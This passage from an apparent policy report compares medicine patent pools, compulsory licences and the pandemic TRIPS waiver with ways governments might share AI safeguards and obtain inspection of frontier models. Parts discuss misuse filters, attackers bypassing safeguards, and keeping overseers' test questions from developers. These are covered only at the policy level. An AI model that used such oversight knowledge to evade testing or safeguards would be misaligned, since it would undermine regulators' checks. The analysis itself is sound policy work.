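5. It pays Roche no royalty in low-income countries, 5% of net sales in lower-middle-income countries and 10% in upper-middle-income ones, and only where a patent applies.
6. It reports side effects to Roche and lets Roche use any improvements free of charge.

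On sales of $1 million, the company would owe Roche $50,000 in India, $100,000 in South Africa and nothing in Kenya, where Roche has no patent.

The pool's quality rules rely on regulators that can already demand data and inspect factories, and the pool does not test the medicines itself. An AI pool could not easily copy these rules, because no equivalent body certifies that a company running someone else's frontier model has kept the model's safeguards working.

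Charles Gore, director of the Medicines Patent Pool, says in Managing IP's *Medicines Patent Pool model increases access to medicine with solid business case* that patent owners who join get royalties and a higher place in an index that ranks drug companies on access. The threat of compulsory licences gives them another reason to join. CERDI (2026), a French centre for development economics, describes a model of the pool in which owners join only if they earn at least as much as they would by licensing on their own.

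Drug companies can often meet that condition because they earn most of their money in rich countries and can keep those markets for themselves. A frontier developer would find this harder, because one copy of a model's weights sent outside the licensed countries could serve customers everywhere, while a diverted pill displaces only one sale.

### What the pool changed

By the end of 2025, the pool's licensees had supplied nearly 168 million patient-years of treatment (one patient-year is one person's treatment for one year), according to the Medicines Patent Pool's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). But many of those patients would have got the medicines anyway. The pool modelled what would have happened without its licences and estimated that they added 6.7 million patient-years, about 4% of the total.

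Galasso and Schankerman (2020), in *Licensing Life-Saving Drugs for Developing Countries*, estimated the pool's effect from data on 173 products for HIV, hepatitis C and tuberculosis in 129 countries between 2005 and 2018. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in licensing after a drug entered the pool for a particular country with the change over the same period for drugs and countries outside the pool. Entry raised the chance that at least one generic company had a licence by 66 percentage points. The average chance was 13% for drugs and countries that never entered.

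The pool might have chosen drugs that were about to attract more licences anyway. To check this, Galasso and Schankerman used the pool's 2010 priority list, which included 83 of the products they were studying. The pool tried to negotiate for all 83 but obtained only 38.5%, so they could compare those with the ones it failed to obtain. The estimated effect was 60 points, almost the same as before. They also compared countries just above and just below the World Bank's threshold for upper-middle income, and again found a large increase in licensing.

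The effect on actual medicines was much smaller. Galasso and Schankerman had sales data for 32 countries, and combined them with their licensing results to compare drugs inside and outside the pool:

| | Outside the pool | In the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a generic company has a licence | 11% | 84% |
| Chance that a licensed company launches the drug | 7% | 10% |

One reason is that the pool licenses many countries together, but a manufacturer launches a drug only in those where it expects a profit. The original owners also became less likely to sell a drug in a country once it entered the pool there. Generic companies took years to start selling, so the chance that anyone sold the drug initially fell by about five percentage points. Sales volumes later rose while revenue stayed about the same, which implies lower prices. The journal version, Galasso and Schankerman (2024), reports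 the same contrast between licences and launches.

These figures probably understate the pool's benefits, because the sales data leave out many of the poorest countries and more than half of the pool's licences in the sample were less than five years old. *Global Drug Diffusion and Innovation with the Medicines Patent Pool* (Wang, 2019) also used difference-in-differences, but studied the HIV drugs that more than 100 countries bought from 2000 to 2017. Adding a drug to the pool for a country raised the generic share there by about seven percentage points, according to Wang's university, UMass Amherst, and by more where the drug had a patent. Companies outside the pool also ran more trials using its compounds.

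A gain of seven points is useful for such a cheap organisation. Galasso and Schankerman estimate the benefits they could measure at about $27 million for 2010 to 2018, which they consider far too low, against operating costs of $22.9 million for 2010 to 2015. But both studies suggest judging a pool by the medicines that reach patients, because the number of licences is a much weaker measure.

### The Covid-19 licences

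During the pandemic, the pool obtained licences for three antiviral pills before regulators had authorised the originals.

| Medicine | Owner | Generic manufacturers | Countries they could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molnupiravir | MSD | 27 | 106 |
| Nirmatrelvir with ritonavir | Pfizer | 36 | 95 |
| Ensitrelvir | Shionogi | 7 | 117 |

Together the licences covered 119 countries with 56% of the world's people. Owners charged no royalties during the WHO-declared global emergency. The first generic version of Pfizer's drug won WHO approval a year after regulators cleared the original, a gap that had previously been at least three or four years. Even so, demand was low. By the time the generics were ready, vaccines had been available for more than a year, and many countries were diagnosing too few patients early enough to treat them.

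Manufacturers could license the patents with or without the owners' secret know-how. About 80% of Pfizer's licensees took the know-how, but only 18% of MSD's did. Those that took it could sell only in the countries listed in the licence, while the others could also sell wherever no patent applied. The owners therefore used their secrets to impose limits that their patents could not. Roche's 2026 licence drops this restriction, which Menghaney and Baker consider an improvement. A frontier developer would have even more reason to demand such limits, because most of what it could share is secret.

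### The countries left out

Critics complain that the pool's licences often exclude middle-income countries, where many patients are poor. Pfizer's licence left out Argentina, Brazil and Thailand. The licences for the leading HIV treatment left out Colombia, where the patent owner asked for several thousand dollars per patient a year. Licensed countries paid less than $45. Colombia eventually issued a compulsory licence.

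Galasso and Schankerman's data support the critics. The pool's licences covered 56% of drug and country combinations where income per head was up to $500 below the upper-middle-income threshold, but only 18% where it was up to $500 above. The two groups of countries had similar populations, HIV rates and health spending.

The pool replies that its licences are voluntary, so owners usually keep the markets where they expect to make money. It tries to include more countries by offering owners higher royalties or separating public from private buyers. In 2025, for example, it extended a licence for an HIV prevention drug to private markets in ten countries, including India and Egypt. Roche's licence covers Argentina, Brazil and Mexico at the 10% royalty but excludes China.

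The reply is reasonable, but the critics' main point still holds, since owners share most readily where they have least to lose. The same pattern would be awkward for AI oversight because Britain, Japan and the EU, which have the institutes and laws to check frontier models, are also among the markets a developer would least want to give up.

### The pool that asked for know-how

The WHO launched a more ambitious scheme, the Covid-19 Technology Access Pool, in May 2020, after Costa Rica's president proposed that countries share technology to fight the virus. The WHO sought know-how, data and biological materials as well as patents, for vaccines and tests as well as treatments.

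No major vaccine developer contributed to the scheme. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, called the idea "nonsense" and "dangerous" when it began. Most contributions came from public research bodies. In August 2023, after declaring the emergency over, the WHO announced licences from Spain's national research council, the University of Chile and the Taiwanese vaccine company Medigen.

The vaccine companies had little reason to join. Rich governments had already ordered enormous numbers of doses without requiring the companies to share their methods, and no government forced them to. The companies also had more to lose than the owners of the antiviral pills, because a company that has learned to make mRNA vaccines can apply much of that knowledge to other products, even after a patent licence ends.

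Teaching other manufacturers also takes time, even when the company teaching them is willing. Afrigen, the South African company that developed its own version of Moderna's vaccine, trained manufacturers in 13 countries. By the end of 2025, three of those manufacturers had completed the technology transfer, according to the Medicines Patent Pool.

The WHO has since replaced the scheme with a broader Health Technology Access Pool. The South Korean company SD Biosensor licensed its rapid testing technology through the pool, and the Nigerian company Codix Bio is now learning to use that technology for malaria and HIV tests. This shows that an established company will sometimes share know-how, but the know-how was for a diagnostic kit, which is not a product at the centre of its industry. AI model weights and training methods are much closer to the vaccine companies' secrets than to that kind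 of know-how.

### An owner that bypassed the pool

An owner willing to share may still prefer to choose the recipients itself. Gilead, an American company, had already put several HIV drugs into the Medicines Patent Pool when it developed lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV infection for six months. In October 2024 it licensed lenacapavir directly to six manufacturers, which could supply 120 countries without paying royalties.

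Patients in those countries may do about as well as they would have under a pool licence. In 2025 two of the manufacturers agreed to supply the drug for about $40 a year from 2027, compared with an American list price of about $28,000. But Gilead chose the manufacturers and the countries. It left out Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Peru, although volunteers in all four had taken part in its trials. The pool might not have got those countries included either, but it would have published the terms and invited any qualified manufacturer to apply.

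Frontier developers already share access as Gilead did, by choosing the recipients themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to American testers but not to the British institute, and there was no intermediary with published criteria to question that choice.

### What AI companies have agreed to share

In April 2026, AI companies set up their own scheme, the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL). *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* (Scherer, 2026) names the founders as Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and the drug company Genentech. SAIL had nine members at that time, including the payments company Block and the design software company Figma. OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet, Nvidia and xAI had not joined.

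Each member of SAIL lets the others use its patents for foundation models (large models that can serve many purposes) and for the software that trains and supports them. The agreement excludes hardware, user applications, interfaces and versions of a model made for a particular field. Members pay $25,000 a year and no royalties. In *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026), the law firm CMS says SAIL is probably the first patent pool for such models, but Scherer does not call it a pool because nobody pays royalties.

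The members together hold more than 33,000 patents, according to the patent news site ip fray, but the agreement would cover only a small part of the largest portfolios. Scherer cites an analysis in which about 4.3% of IBM's patents and 3% of Microsoft's would qualify. IBM would supply 60% of the shared patents, Microsoft 32% and Anthropic 0.3%. Anthropic is the only founder whose main business is selling frontier models.

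Anthropic therefore gets permission to use thousands of other companies' inventions and offers very few patents in return. Its most valuable assets are secrets, which SAIL doesn't require it to share. IBM and Microsoft gain protection from lawsuits and a simpler legal position. Linda Biel, who manages SAIL, says it is meant to let companies spend money on innovation instead of legal disputes.

SAIL has almost no bearing on safety at present. Its patent licences do not supply weights, training methods or test results, and they give no government a right to inspect a model. If IBM patented a way to detect misuse, Microsoft could usefully adopt it without negotiating, but patents do not appear to be what stops developers from using each other's safeguards. SAIL might even speed up development and so leave overseers slightly less time, if Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation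 Foundation, a Washington think tank, is right to suspect that Anthropic thought patent licensing could slow its progress.

SAIL's members are also all North American. Biel has not ruled out Chinese companies but does not want to admit any with "a history of not respecting IP rights". The American accusations of distillation could make it hard for DeepSeek or Alibaba to qualify.

Although OpenAI and Google are absent, they do cooperate with rivals elsewhere. Both belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which manages open-source software for AI agents and also includes Anthropic and Microsoft. Every developer gains if its agents can connect to the same tools, so they give up little by sharing that software.

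### What a pool of safety methods would need

A developer might also lose little by sharing the methods that make its models safer. The closest existing arrangement is probably the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed in 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities and dangerous abilities. A pool would go further by providing working safeguards to other developers on standard terms.

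Suppose an American developer has built a filter that recognises requests for help with making a dangerous virus, and a smaller French developer wants to use it. The filter is itself a small model, so the French developer would need its weights or training examples as well as a patent licence. Because some of those examples would be dangerous to publish, the pool would have to vet recipients and bind them to secrecy, as the medicines pool does with its know-how packages.

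Roche's free tablets suggest that the French developer would also need to run the original filter and its own copy on the same requests, to check that the copy catches as many. An independent body would then have to confirm the result, as the WHO does for generic medicines. The British institute could do this, since it already tests how well safeguards resist attack.

Safeguards also lose effectiveness faster than medicines because attackers keep finding new ways around them. The American developer would have to send updates, and any member that discovered a bypass would have to tell the others quickly. Baloxavir licensees have a similar duty to report side effects to Roche. Governments would also have to cooperate, because export rules could stop an American company from sending the filter to France.

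Some methods would be harder to share because they also improve the product. A technique that makes a model follow safety rules more reliably may also help it follow customers' instructions. The pool could limit the technique to safety work, but it would struggle to detect violations. Competition authorities might also object to rivals agreeing on how to build their products. Wang writes in The Conversation that American patent pools gradually disappeared after a 1945 Supreme Court decision brought them under closer scrutiny, and returned only in the 1990s.

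Developers have a good reason to contribute safeguards to a pool, since a disaster involving one company's model could bring stricter rules for all of them. But safeguards have become commercially valuable. Anthropic reportedly had to tighten its safeguards to end the export dispute of June 2026, and a developer that can get a model approved sooner than its rivals may not want to help them catch up. A pool might have to begin with filters for the worst dangers, such as biological weapons, because few customers consider those filters when they choose a model.

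A safety pool should not give developers the secret questions that overseers use in their tests, though safety institutes could exchange those questions among themselves. Studies of the medicines pool also suggest judging a safety pool by how many developers run its safeguards rather than how many join, since joining would be easy. An institute in Tokyo that joined would learn how developers try to block requests about viruses and could design harder tests. It would still need a developer's agreement to run those tests on an American model.

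## What compulsory licensing disputes over medicines show

Patent pools depend on owners agreeing to share their patents. Colombia, which was not covered by the pool's licence for the HIV drug dolutegravir, got generic copies in 2025 by issuing a compulsory licence. Governments have issued, announced or received requests for such licences on medicines about 150 times since 2001. The resulting disputes show when a state can override a foreign patent owner, and how the owner and its home government may respond.

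### Two ways to license a drug without its owner

Article 31 of TRIPS sets the procedure for a compulsory licence but lets each country choose the grounds for granting one. Under Colombian law, for example, an excessive price is sufficient grounds.

A company that wants to make the drug can apply for a licence itself. India granted such a licence in March 2012 for Nexavar, a cancer drug owned by the German company Bayer. Bayer refused to license the drug to the Indian company Natco, which then applied to the patent office. Bayer was charging about 280,000 rupees ($5,500) a month, and the office found that only about 2% of eligible patients were getting the drug. It let Natco sell a copy for 8,800 rupees ($175) a month on condition that it paid Bayer a 6% royalty, which an appeal board later raised to 7%. India's Supreme Court rejected Bayer's last appeal in 2014.

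A government can also license itself, or a supplier it chooses, for public non-commercial use. This is quicker because the government doesn't have to negotiate with the patent owner first. It also doesn't have to identify every patent on the product in advance, according to *Report on Compulsory Licensing Provisions in the National Patent Legislation* (Baker, 2025), a Boston University study of 15 middle-income countries. This helps a great deal because companies often hold separate patents on a drug's doses, ingredients and manufacturing methods. The United States uses this route heavily, and during the pandemic it let dozens of contractors infringe patents and left the owners to claim compensation from the government.

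Even with a compulsory licence, a copy of a medicine needs a regulator's approval before it can be sold. Some countries forbid their regulators to rely on the original company's trial data to approve a copy for several years. Romania's only attempt at a compulsory licence, for hepatitis C medicines in 2015, failed because of such a rule.

### Thailand and Abbott

Governments were nervous about using Article 31 at first. When South Africa passed a law in the 1990s to allow cheaper imports of medicines, 39 drug companies and trade associations sued, and the United States threatened trade sanctions. African members of the WTO asked for the rules to be clarified, which led to the Doha Declaration of November 2001. It confirmed that each government may choose its own grounds for a compulsory licence and decide what counts as a national emergency.

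In November 2006 Thailand issued a compulsory licence that let its state-owned drug maker supply generic efavirenz, an HIV drug sold by the American company Merck. The price fell from about 1,400 baht a month to 650. Thailand added licences for Abbott's HIV drug Kaletra and a heart medicine in January 2007, and for four cancer drugs in 2008. One of the cancer licences never took effect because the owner, Novartis, donated the drug.

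Abbott retaliated by withdrawing its applications to register new medicines in Thailand. These included a version of Kaletra that did not need refrigeration, an advantage in a hot country. The compulsory licence could not prevent this, because such a licence lets a government permit copies but not force a company to launch a product. In April 2007 Abbott also offered Kaletra to more than 40 poorer countries for $1,000 a year, less than half of what Thailand had been paying.

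The US government put Thailand on a list of countries with serious intellectual property problems and cited the licences as a reason. Nobody brought a case at the WTO. The studies that Baker cites estimate that the licences saved the Thai government about $370 million over five years and let 84,158 more patients get the medicines. On those figures, the benefits of the licences outweighed the harm from the retaliation.

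The retaliation did not reverse Thailand's compulsory licences, but the country has issued no more of them since 2008. Baker gives several likely reasons, including fear of reprisals and the companies' greater willingness to negotiate prices.

### Brazil and Colombia

Brazil threatened drug companies with compulsory licences for years before it issued one. In 2005, for example, Abbott cut the price of Kaletra from $1.17 to $0.63 a capsule after such a threat. In 2007 Merck offered Brazil 30% off the $1.59 daily price of efavirenz. Brazil wanted the price Merck charged Thailand, about $0.65, and issued a licence in May when Merck refused.

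Brazil bought Indian copies of efavirenz for about $0.45 a day while a public laboratory learned to make the drug. The laboratory began supplying it in early 2009, nearly two years after Brazil issued the compulsory licence. Efavirenz is an ordinary pill with a published patent, so the delay suggests that even in the easiest cases a patent can leave out much of what a manufacturer needs to know.

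Colombia's health ministry declared in October 2023 that the public interest justified a compulsory licence for dolutegravir, and the trade authority granted it in April 2024. The price fell from about $1,224 per patient a year to $44, according to López Méndez's *Colombian civil society’s fight for access to affordable medicines*. *Colombia Lenacapavir Access Snapshot* (2026), from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, puts the saving at about $73 million. The government imported more than 819,000 bottles, enough for about 50,000 people through 2026.

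The trade authority set a royalty of 0.11 Colombian pesos per milligram for the owners, ViiV Healthcare and Shionogi (Schouten, 2024, *Notes on April 23, 2024 Decision by Colombia Superintendence*). A patient who takes the standard 50 milligrams a day uses 18,250 milligrams a year, so the owners earn about 2,000 pesos, or roughly 50 US cents, per patient each year. The companies objected that the calculation ignored their research costs.

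| Licence | Price before | Price after | Royalty | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand, efavirenz, 2006 | 1,400 baht a month | 650 baht | 0.5% | US priority list; Abbott withdrew new drugs after the licence on Kaletra |
| Brazil, efavirenz, 2007 | $1.59 a day | $0.45 | 1.5% | Criticism from the US and EU |
| India, Nexavar, 2012 | 280,000 rupees a month | 8,800 rupees | 6%, later 7% | Special US review of India; appeals by Bayer |
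| Colombia, dolutegravir, 2024 | $1,224 a year | $44 | 0.11 pesos per milligram | Lawsuits by the owners; US criticism |

Colombia won a large discount but benefited from it only briefly. The first pills arrived in February 2025, 16 months after the ministry's declaration, and the main patent expired 14 months later. Some of the organisations that manage health insurance were also slow to provide the treatment. The patent owners took Colombia to the court of the Andean Community, a regional trade bloc, which rejected their complaint the day before the patent expired. Three cases in Colombian courts were still pending, according to Public Citizen's *Colombia wins favorable ruling at the Andean Tribunal* (2026).

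A similar timetable would be too slow for checking a frontier model. Anthropic released Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 within five months in 2026, so an overseer that waited 16 months would probably be testing a model the developer had already replaced.

### Canada's only export

Thailand and Brazil could make medicines themselves, but a country without drug factories has to import its generics. If the drug is also patented in the exporting country, the manufacturer needs a second licence there, and Article 31 requires it to sell mainly in its own market. In the Doha Declaration, WTO members called for a solution to this problem, and in 2003 they agreed on a special procedure for exports, which became Article 31bis in 2017.

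The route, which Baker calls "labyrinthine", involves a lot of paperwork. The importing country tells the WTO which drug it needs and how much. The exporting government then issues a licence for that amount, and the manufacturer must make its pills look different from the original to make them harder to divert to richer markets.

Canada passed a law in 2004 to allow exports of medicines made under compulsory licences, and the Canadian company Apotex developed a pill that combined three HIV drugs. The government first had to add the pill to a list of eligible products, and Canada's medicines regulator had to approve it. Apotex then needed a country willing to order it. Rwanda came forward in July 2007, and the first shipment left in September 2008.

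The process took nearly four years, according to Dunn, ’t Hoen and colleagues (2026), in *TRIPS flexibilities help change policy and practice to increase access to medicines*. They found five attempts to use the export route between 2001 and 2024, and only this one succeeded. In 2021 Bolivia tried to get a Covid-19 vaccine from Canada in the same way, but Canada never added the vaccine to its list.

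The export to Rwanda took a long time even without opposition from the Canadian government. A country that wanted an American model would have more difficulty, because it would need help from the U.S. government, which might not want the model to leave the country.

### American trade pressure

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) has reviewed other countries' intellectual property rules every year since 1989 and publishes the results in the Special 301 report, named after a section of American trade law. Countries that cause concern go on a Watch List, more serious cases go on a Priority Watch List, and the worst offenders become Priority Foreign Countries. After naming a Priority Foreign Country, USTR has 30 days to decide whether to open an investigation, which can lead to trade sanctions.

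A place on one of the lower lists carries no direct penalty, but it is a warning that harsher measures may follow. American officials have also made threats outside the report. In 2016, when Colombia was considering a licence for the cancer drug imatinib, they threatened to withdraw financial support for the country's peace process, according to *Medicine procurement and the use of flexibilities* (‘t Hoen, Veraldi and colleagues, 2018). Switzerland, where the drug's owner Novartis is based, also objected. Colombia limited the drug's price but did not issue the licence.

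US policy softened for a while. In April 2024, within days of Colombia's dolutegravir licence, USTR announced that it would not criticise countries for using compulsory licences within WTO rules. Public Citizen's *USTR Respects Fight for Medicine Access, Within WTO Rules* called this "an important evolution".

In PhRMA's *Special 301 Submission 2026* (2026), the American drug industry asked the US government to prioritise "compulsory licensing threats in Colombia". USTR's *2026 Special 301 Report* (2026) then expressed serious concerns about governments that "unfairly issue, threaten to issue, or encourage others to issue compulsory licenses". It named Colombia, India, Indonesia, Russia and Türkiye as countries to monitor.

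The Office of the US Trade Representative now wants governments to use compulsory licences only in "extremely limited circumstances" and after every effort to reach a deal with the patent owner. This is stricter than Article 31 of the TRIPS Agreement, so a country can follow the treaty and still face American pressure.

Argentina shows that the pressure can change laws. It signed a trade agreement with the United States in February 2026 and the next month repealed rules that had made some drug patents harder to get. USTR moved Argentina down to the Watch List and cited the repeal as a major step. Critics at Public Citizen (2026) see such trade agreements as a stronger form of bullying because they bind the other country to change its laws. But Argentina was negotiating over much more than medicines, so the report's separate influence is hard to judge.

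An order to hand over a model's weights would probably provoke a similar response. USTR already complains about "forced technology transfer", which it says includes transfers made under government pressure. A demand to test a model on the developer's own computers fits that description much less closely, so a government that asked only for testing could better answer the complaint.

### How often licences and threats succeed

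The famous disputes over compulsory licensing are not typical. 't Hoen and colleagues found that between 2001 and 2016, most governments that used these powers did so with little publicity, as part of routine purchasing, mainly of HIV medicines. The licences in Thailand, Brazil and India drew much harsher reactions.

Dunn and colleagues extended the count to 2024 and found 149 cases in which a government issued a compulsory licence, announced that it intended to, or received a formal request for one.

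| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Government issued the licence | 91 | 61% |
| Owner offered a discount, a donation or a voluntary licence instead | 23 | 15% |
| No licence and no such offer | 26 | 17% |
| Still pending | 9 | 6% |

In about three-quarters of the cases, the government either issued a licence or got an offer from the owner. The 23 offers are the best evidence that a threat can be enough, though some owners might have cut their prices anyway. The count leaves out private threats, which may be common when a health ministry negotiates with a drug company.

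Who makes the threat seems to matter. Campaign groups started 32 of the cases, which led to only three licences and eight discounts or donations. A company has less reason to concede if it doubts the government will act on the campaigners' request.

Governments have also become less likely to issue a licence once a case begins. They did so in 70% of the cases that began by 2016 but in only a third of those that began later, although a quarter of the later cases were still pending. More than half of the cases since 2015 came from rich countries, where patients often want expensive treatments for cancer or rare diseases and patent owners could lose a lot of revenue.

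When governments issue compulsory licences, prices usually fall sharply. Baker cites a study of 24 cases in which the average cut was between 66% and 74%. In the 15 countries covered by the Boston University study, governments or applicants had made 33 attempts at compulsory licensing since 2000. At least 20 succeeded, including eight in Ecuador. Five of the countries had no recorded attempts.

The quality of a country's legislation did not explain how many compulsory licences it issued. Thailand issued seven under a law that uses only some of the freedom TRIPS allows, while Colombia, whose law has some of the broadest grounds for licensing in the study, had issued only one. Baker concludes that a workable law is necessary but that political will, outside pressure and access to a supplier may matter more.

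### What a government would need to override an AI developer

Thailand, Brazil and Colombia could all get the drug they needed from a company other than the patent holder, whereas a frontier model has no such alternative supplier. Indian companies made efavirenz because India did not grant patents on medicines themselves until 2005. They made dolutegravir under a licence from the Medicines Patent Pool, which lets its manufacturers supply an excluded country that has issued a compulsory licence. The voluntary scheme that excluded Colombia therefore helped create the suppliers Colombia later used.

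Manufacturers could also copy these drugs eventually without learning the owner's secrets. Ordinary compulsory licensing laws would do little to help a government get a model's weights. Of the 15 countries in the Boston University study, only Turkey requires a patent owner to give the licensee the information needed to use the licence.

Retaliation would also be harder to bear. Abbott could withhold new drugs from Thailand, but it could not take back the generic copies of Kaletra. The developer of a hosted model could cut off a whole country the same day, including hospitals and companies that had nothing to do with the dispute. In the medicine disputes, the United States threatened countries with lost trade or aid but did not stop American companies from selling them drugs. In June 2026, however, it barred foreigners from using two frontier models.

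A country that wants to use a foreign model without the developer's agreement therefore has almost none of the advantages that made the medicine licences work. A country that only wants to inspect a model is in a better position because it doesn't need a copy, but it still has to give the developer a reason to grant its testers access.

### Access to the market as a threat

The most obvious reason is money, because a government can refuse to let a developer sell a model until government testers have examined it. The EU can already restrict a model's access to its market.

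One important weakness of this threat, compared with a compulsory licence, is that carrying it out would also hurt the country's own users. When Thailand licensed Kaletra, Abbott lost sales but Thai patients still got the medicine. If Thailand banned an American model, the developer would lose its sales there and Thai users would lose the model, so the developer might reasonably doubt that the government would go through with the ban.

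The threat becomes more believable if local users have a good alternative, such as a rival model whose developer accepts inspection or one with published weights. Competition between developers could then give an overseer some of the bargaining power that Indian drug companies gave Thailand. It would help little if the overseer wanted to examine the world's strongest model, or if Washington told every American developer to refuse inspection.

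A developer is also more likely to accept a small demand than a large one. For example, a developer that earned a profit of $30 million a year in a medium-sized country would have good reason to accept a week of tests on its own computers if they cost it $1 million. It would be much less likely to hand over the model's weights, because a single leak could cost it more than it would ever earn in that country. Drug companies made a similar calculation when they offered a discount to avoid a compulsory licence.

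A developer would also consider the precedent. If 40 countries each demanded their own week of tests, the tests would cost $40 million a year, and some of the smaller markets would not be worth serving. Governments could avoid this by accepting one shared inspection. Baker recommends something similar for medicines, with middle-income countries issuing their licences together so that generic companies have a large enough market to supply. A joint ban on a model would also be harder to ignore than one country's ban, although the United States could still pressure each country separately.

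Controlling access to a market gives a government no power over a company that does not want to sell there. Colombia's regulator can demand data on any new medicine, but according to MSF, there was no public sign by June 2026 that Gilead had applied to register its HIV prevention drug lenacapavir there. Three months earlier, Colombia had taken the first step towards compulsory licences on two of Gilead's hepatitis C medicines. Nothing shows that the two events are connected, but Colombians cannot easily get lenacapavir in either case.

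A medicine that nobody sells in Colombia cannot harm Colombian patients, but criminals elsewhere could use a powerful AI model to attack Colombian banks even if its developer stayed out of the country to avoid an inspection.

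## What the pandemic waiver of patent rules achieved

Thailand, Brazil and Colombia overrode patents one drug at a time. India and South Africa sought a much broader override in October 2020, when they asked the WTO to suspend most of TRIPS for anything used against Covid-19. The agreement that founded the WTO lets members waive a treaty duty in "exceptional circumstances", and a pandemic plainly qualified. The talks that followed are the best available test of whether governments can agree on an override during an emergency.

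### The proposal and the decision

India and South Africa's first proposal, *Waiver from Certain Provisions of the TRIPS Agreement* (2020), would have released every WTO member from its duty to protect patents, copyright, industrial designs and undisclosed information. No member could have challenged another at the WTO for using the waiver. The two countries left the number of years blank but wanted the waiver to last until most of the world's population was immune.

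Some governments complained that the first proposal was too broad. In May 2021 more than 60 countries, most of them poor, backed a revised proposal (WTO, 2021) that named the products it covered and set a minimum term. The list was so long that the revision was only slightly narrower. WTO members adopted a decision on 17 June 2022, more than 20 months after the first request.

| | Proposal, October 2020 | Revised proposal, May 2021 | Decision, June 2022 |
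|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Anything to prevent, contain or treat Covid-19 | Vaccines, treatments, tests, devices and protective equipment, with their materials and manufacturing methods | Vaccines, with their ingredients and processes |
| Rights | Patents, copyright, designs and undisclosed information | The same four | Patents |
| Countries | All WTO members | All WTO members | Developing countries, with existing vaccine makers encouraged to opt out |
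| Duration | Left blank | At least three years | Five years, which members may extend |

The waiver's sponsors got a longer fixed term than they had asked for but almost none of their other demands. Devex's *WTO finally agrees on a TRIPS deal but not everyone is happy* notes that the deal dropped trade secrets, copyright and designs, and added little to the exemptions countries already had.

Most of the WTO's *Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2022) restates existing powers. For example, it does not require governments to make a manufacturer approach the patent owner first, but Article 31 of TRIPS already drops that step in an emergency. The one real waiver concerns exports. The campaign group Knowledge Ecology International called the result "a narrow and temporary exception to an export restriction, not a waiver" in *The June 17, 2022 WTO Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement*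 (2022). Legal scholars linked to Germany's Max Planck Institute reached much the same view in SIPLA's *Position Statement of 5 July 2022* (2022).

Suppose Egypt authorised a local company to make a patented Covid-19 vaccine. The company would still have to find out how to make it. Article 31 would normally require the company to sell mainly in Egypt, but the decision would let it send every dose to Kenya and Ghana, without the special export licences that delayed Canada's HIV pills for Rwanda. Egypt could set a low payment to the patent owner because the vaccines served a humanitarian programme. It would have to tell the WTO the company's name, the number of doses and their destinations, and Kenya and Ghana would have to try to prevent resale abroad.

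### What the main opponents wanted

The Trump administration opposed the waiver, but on 5 May 2021 the Biden administration came out in support of one for vaccines only. According to *World Trade Organization* (Akhtar 2022), a report for the US Congress, the United States also reportedly wanted to keep China from using the waiver. One draft limited eligibility to developing countries that had exported less than 10% of the world's vaccine doses in 2021, which would have included India and South Africa but excluded China. China objected to being singled out, but promised in May 2022 not to use the waiver if the text merely encouraged vaccine exporters to opt out, as the final version does.

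The EU opposed any suspension of intellectual property rights. Its counterproposal of June 2021 called for fewer export restrictions, more production and easier use of compulsory licences. Shashikant (2023), a legal adviser at the campaign organisation Third World Network, calls the EU obstructive and writes that the EU would accept only a decision about compulsory licences of patents. The final decision relied on compulsory licences, as the EU wanted, and covered only vaccines, as the US wanted.

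Switzerland and the United Kingdom, both home to large drug companies, stayed opposed or sceptical. According to Akhtar, they and other rich countries raised concerns about the waiver's breadth and length, its effect on companies' incentive to innovate, and the quality and safety of copies. Opponents also argued that voluntary licences and the existing exceptions in TRIPS were enough, and Britain could point to AstraZeneca's licence in India as evidence.

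The WTO's founding agreement gives the responsible council 90 days to consider a waiver request, but members kept extending the talks. Although the agreement lets three-quarters of members approve a waiver if they cannot all agree, in practice they decide by consensus, so each vaccine company's home government had a veto. Ministers were due to meet in late 2021, but the Omicron variant forced the WTO to postpone the conference. The United States, the EU, India and South Africa settled most of the compromise among themselves in March 2022, and the other members received the official text in May.

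### Who used it

No country appears to have used the waiver. The US International Trade Commission found that no country had used a compulsory licence for Covid-19 vaccine patents by September 2023, according to IPWatchdog's *ITC Report on TRIPS COVID IP Waiver Extension Plays it Safe* (2023).

The American biotechnology industry takes this as proof that the waiver was unnecessary. *WTO Ministerial ends, no expansion of COVID IP waiver*, published by the industry's trade association on Bio.News, points out that companies made more than 11 billion doses in 2021, enough to give every adult on Earth two shots. But low-income countries got 0.89% of the available doses in the first year of vaccination and 4.71% in the second, according to Amnesty International figures cited in *TRIPS Waiver Decision for Equitable Access to Medical Countermeasures in the Pandemic* (Syam and Abbas, 2024).

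Timing better explains why the waiver went unused. By June 2022, the world no longer lacked vaccine doses. The Serum Institute of India, the largest producer for poorer countries, had stopped making its main Covid-19 vaccine in December 2021, with about 200 million doses unsold. A new manufacturer would have spent a year or more preparing to enter a market that was already shrinking.

The opt-out made matters worse because it was aimed at developing countries that already made Covid-19 vaccines. Medicines Law & Policy's *WTO Covid-19 TRIPS Decision* notes that these countries were the most likely to be able to use the decision. Think Global Health argues that, if the purpose was wider access, restricting importers would have made more sense than restricting exporters.

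### The failure to add tests and treatments

Members gave themselves until 17 December 2022 to decide whether to extend the waiver to tests and treatments. On 6 December, 65 of them proposed doing so. Ten days later, the US Trade Representative asked the International Trade Commission to study the market for these products (USTR, 2022). Geneva Health Files' *A Wait In Vain?* says that this request delayed the decision for a year "in one stroke".

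The study, published in October 2023, gave the sponsors some support. It found that the voluntary licences allowed at least one of four Covid-19 treatments to be sold to only 14.7% of people in upper-middle-income countries. The sponsors tried again in December and failed. The WTO's *Paragraph 8 of the Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2024), a draft report from January, described the discussions as "exhausted". Some members objected to the word, according to KEI's *WTO charts a course for addressing the role of IP*, so the final version in February recorded only that "consensus could not be reached".

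't Hoen said afterwards that the WTO had left out the products for which the decision would have been most useful. She was right about the pills, since a patent licence is usually enough to copy a pill but not a vaccine, which the decision did cover. Extending the decision to pills might not have changed much by 2024, since demand for them was low, but it could have helped the middle-income countries that the patent owners' voluntary licences excluded.

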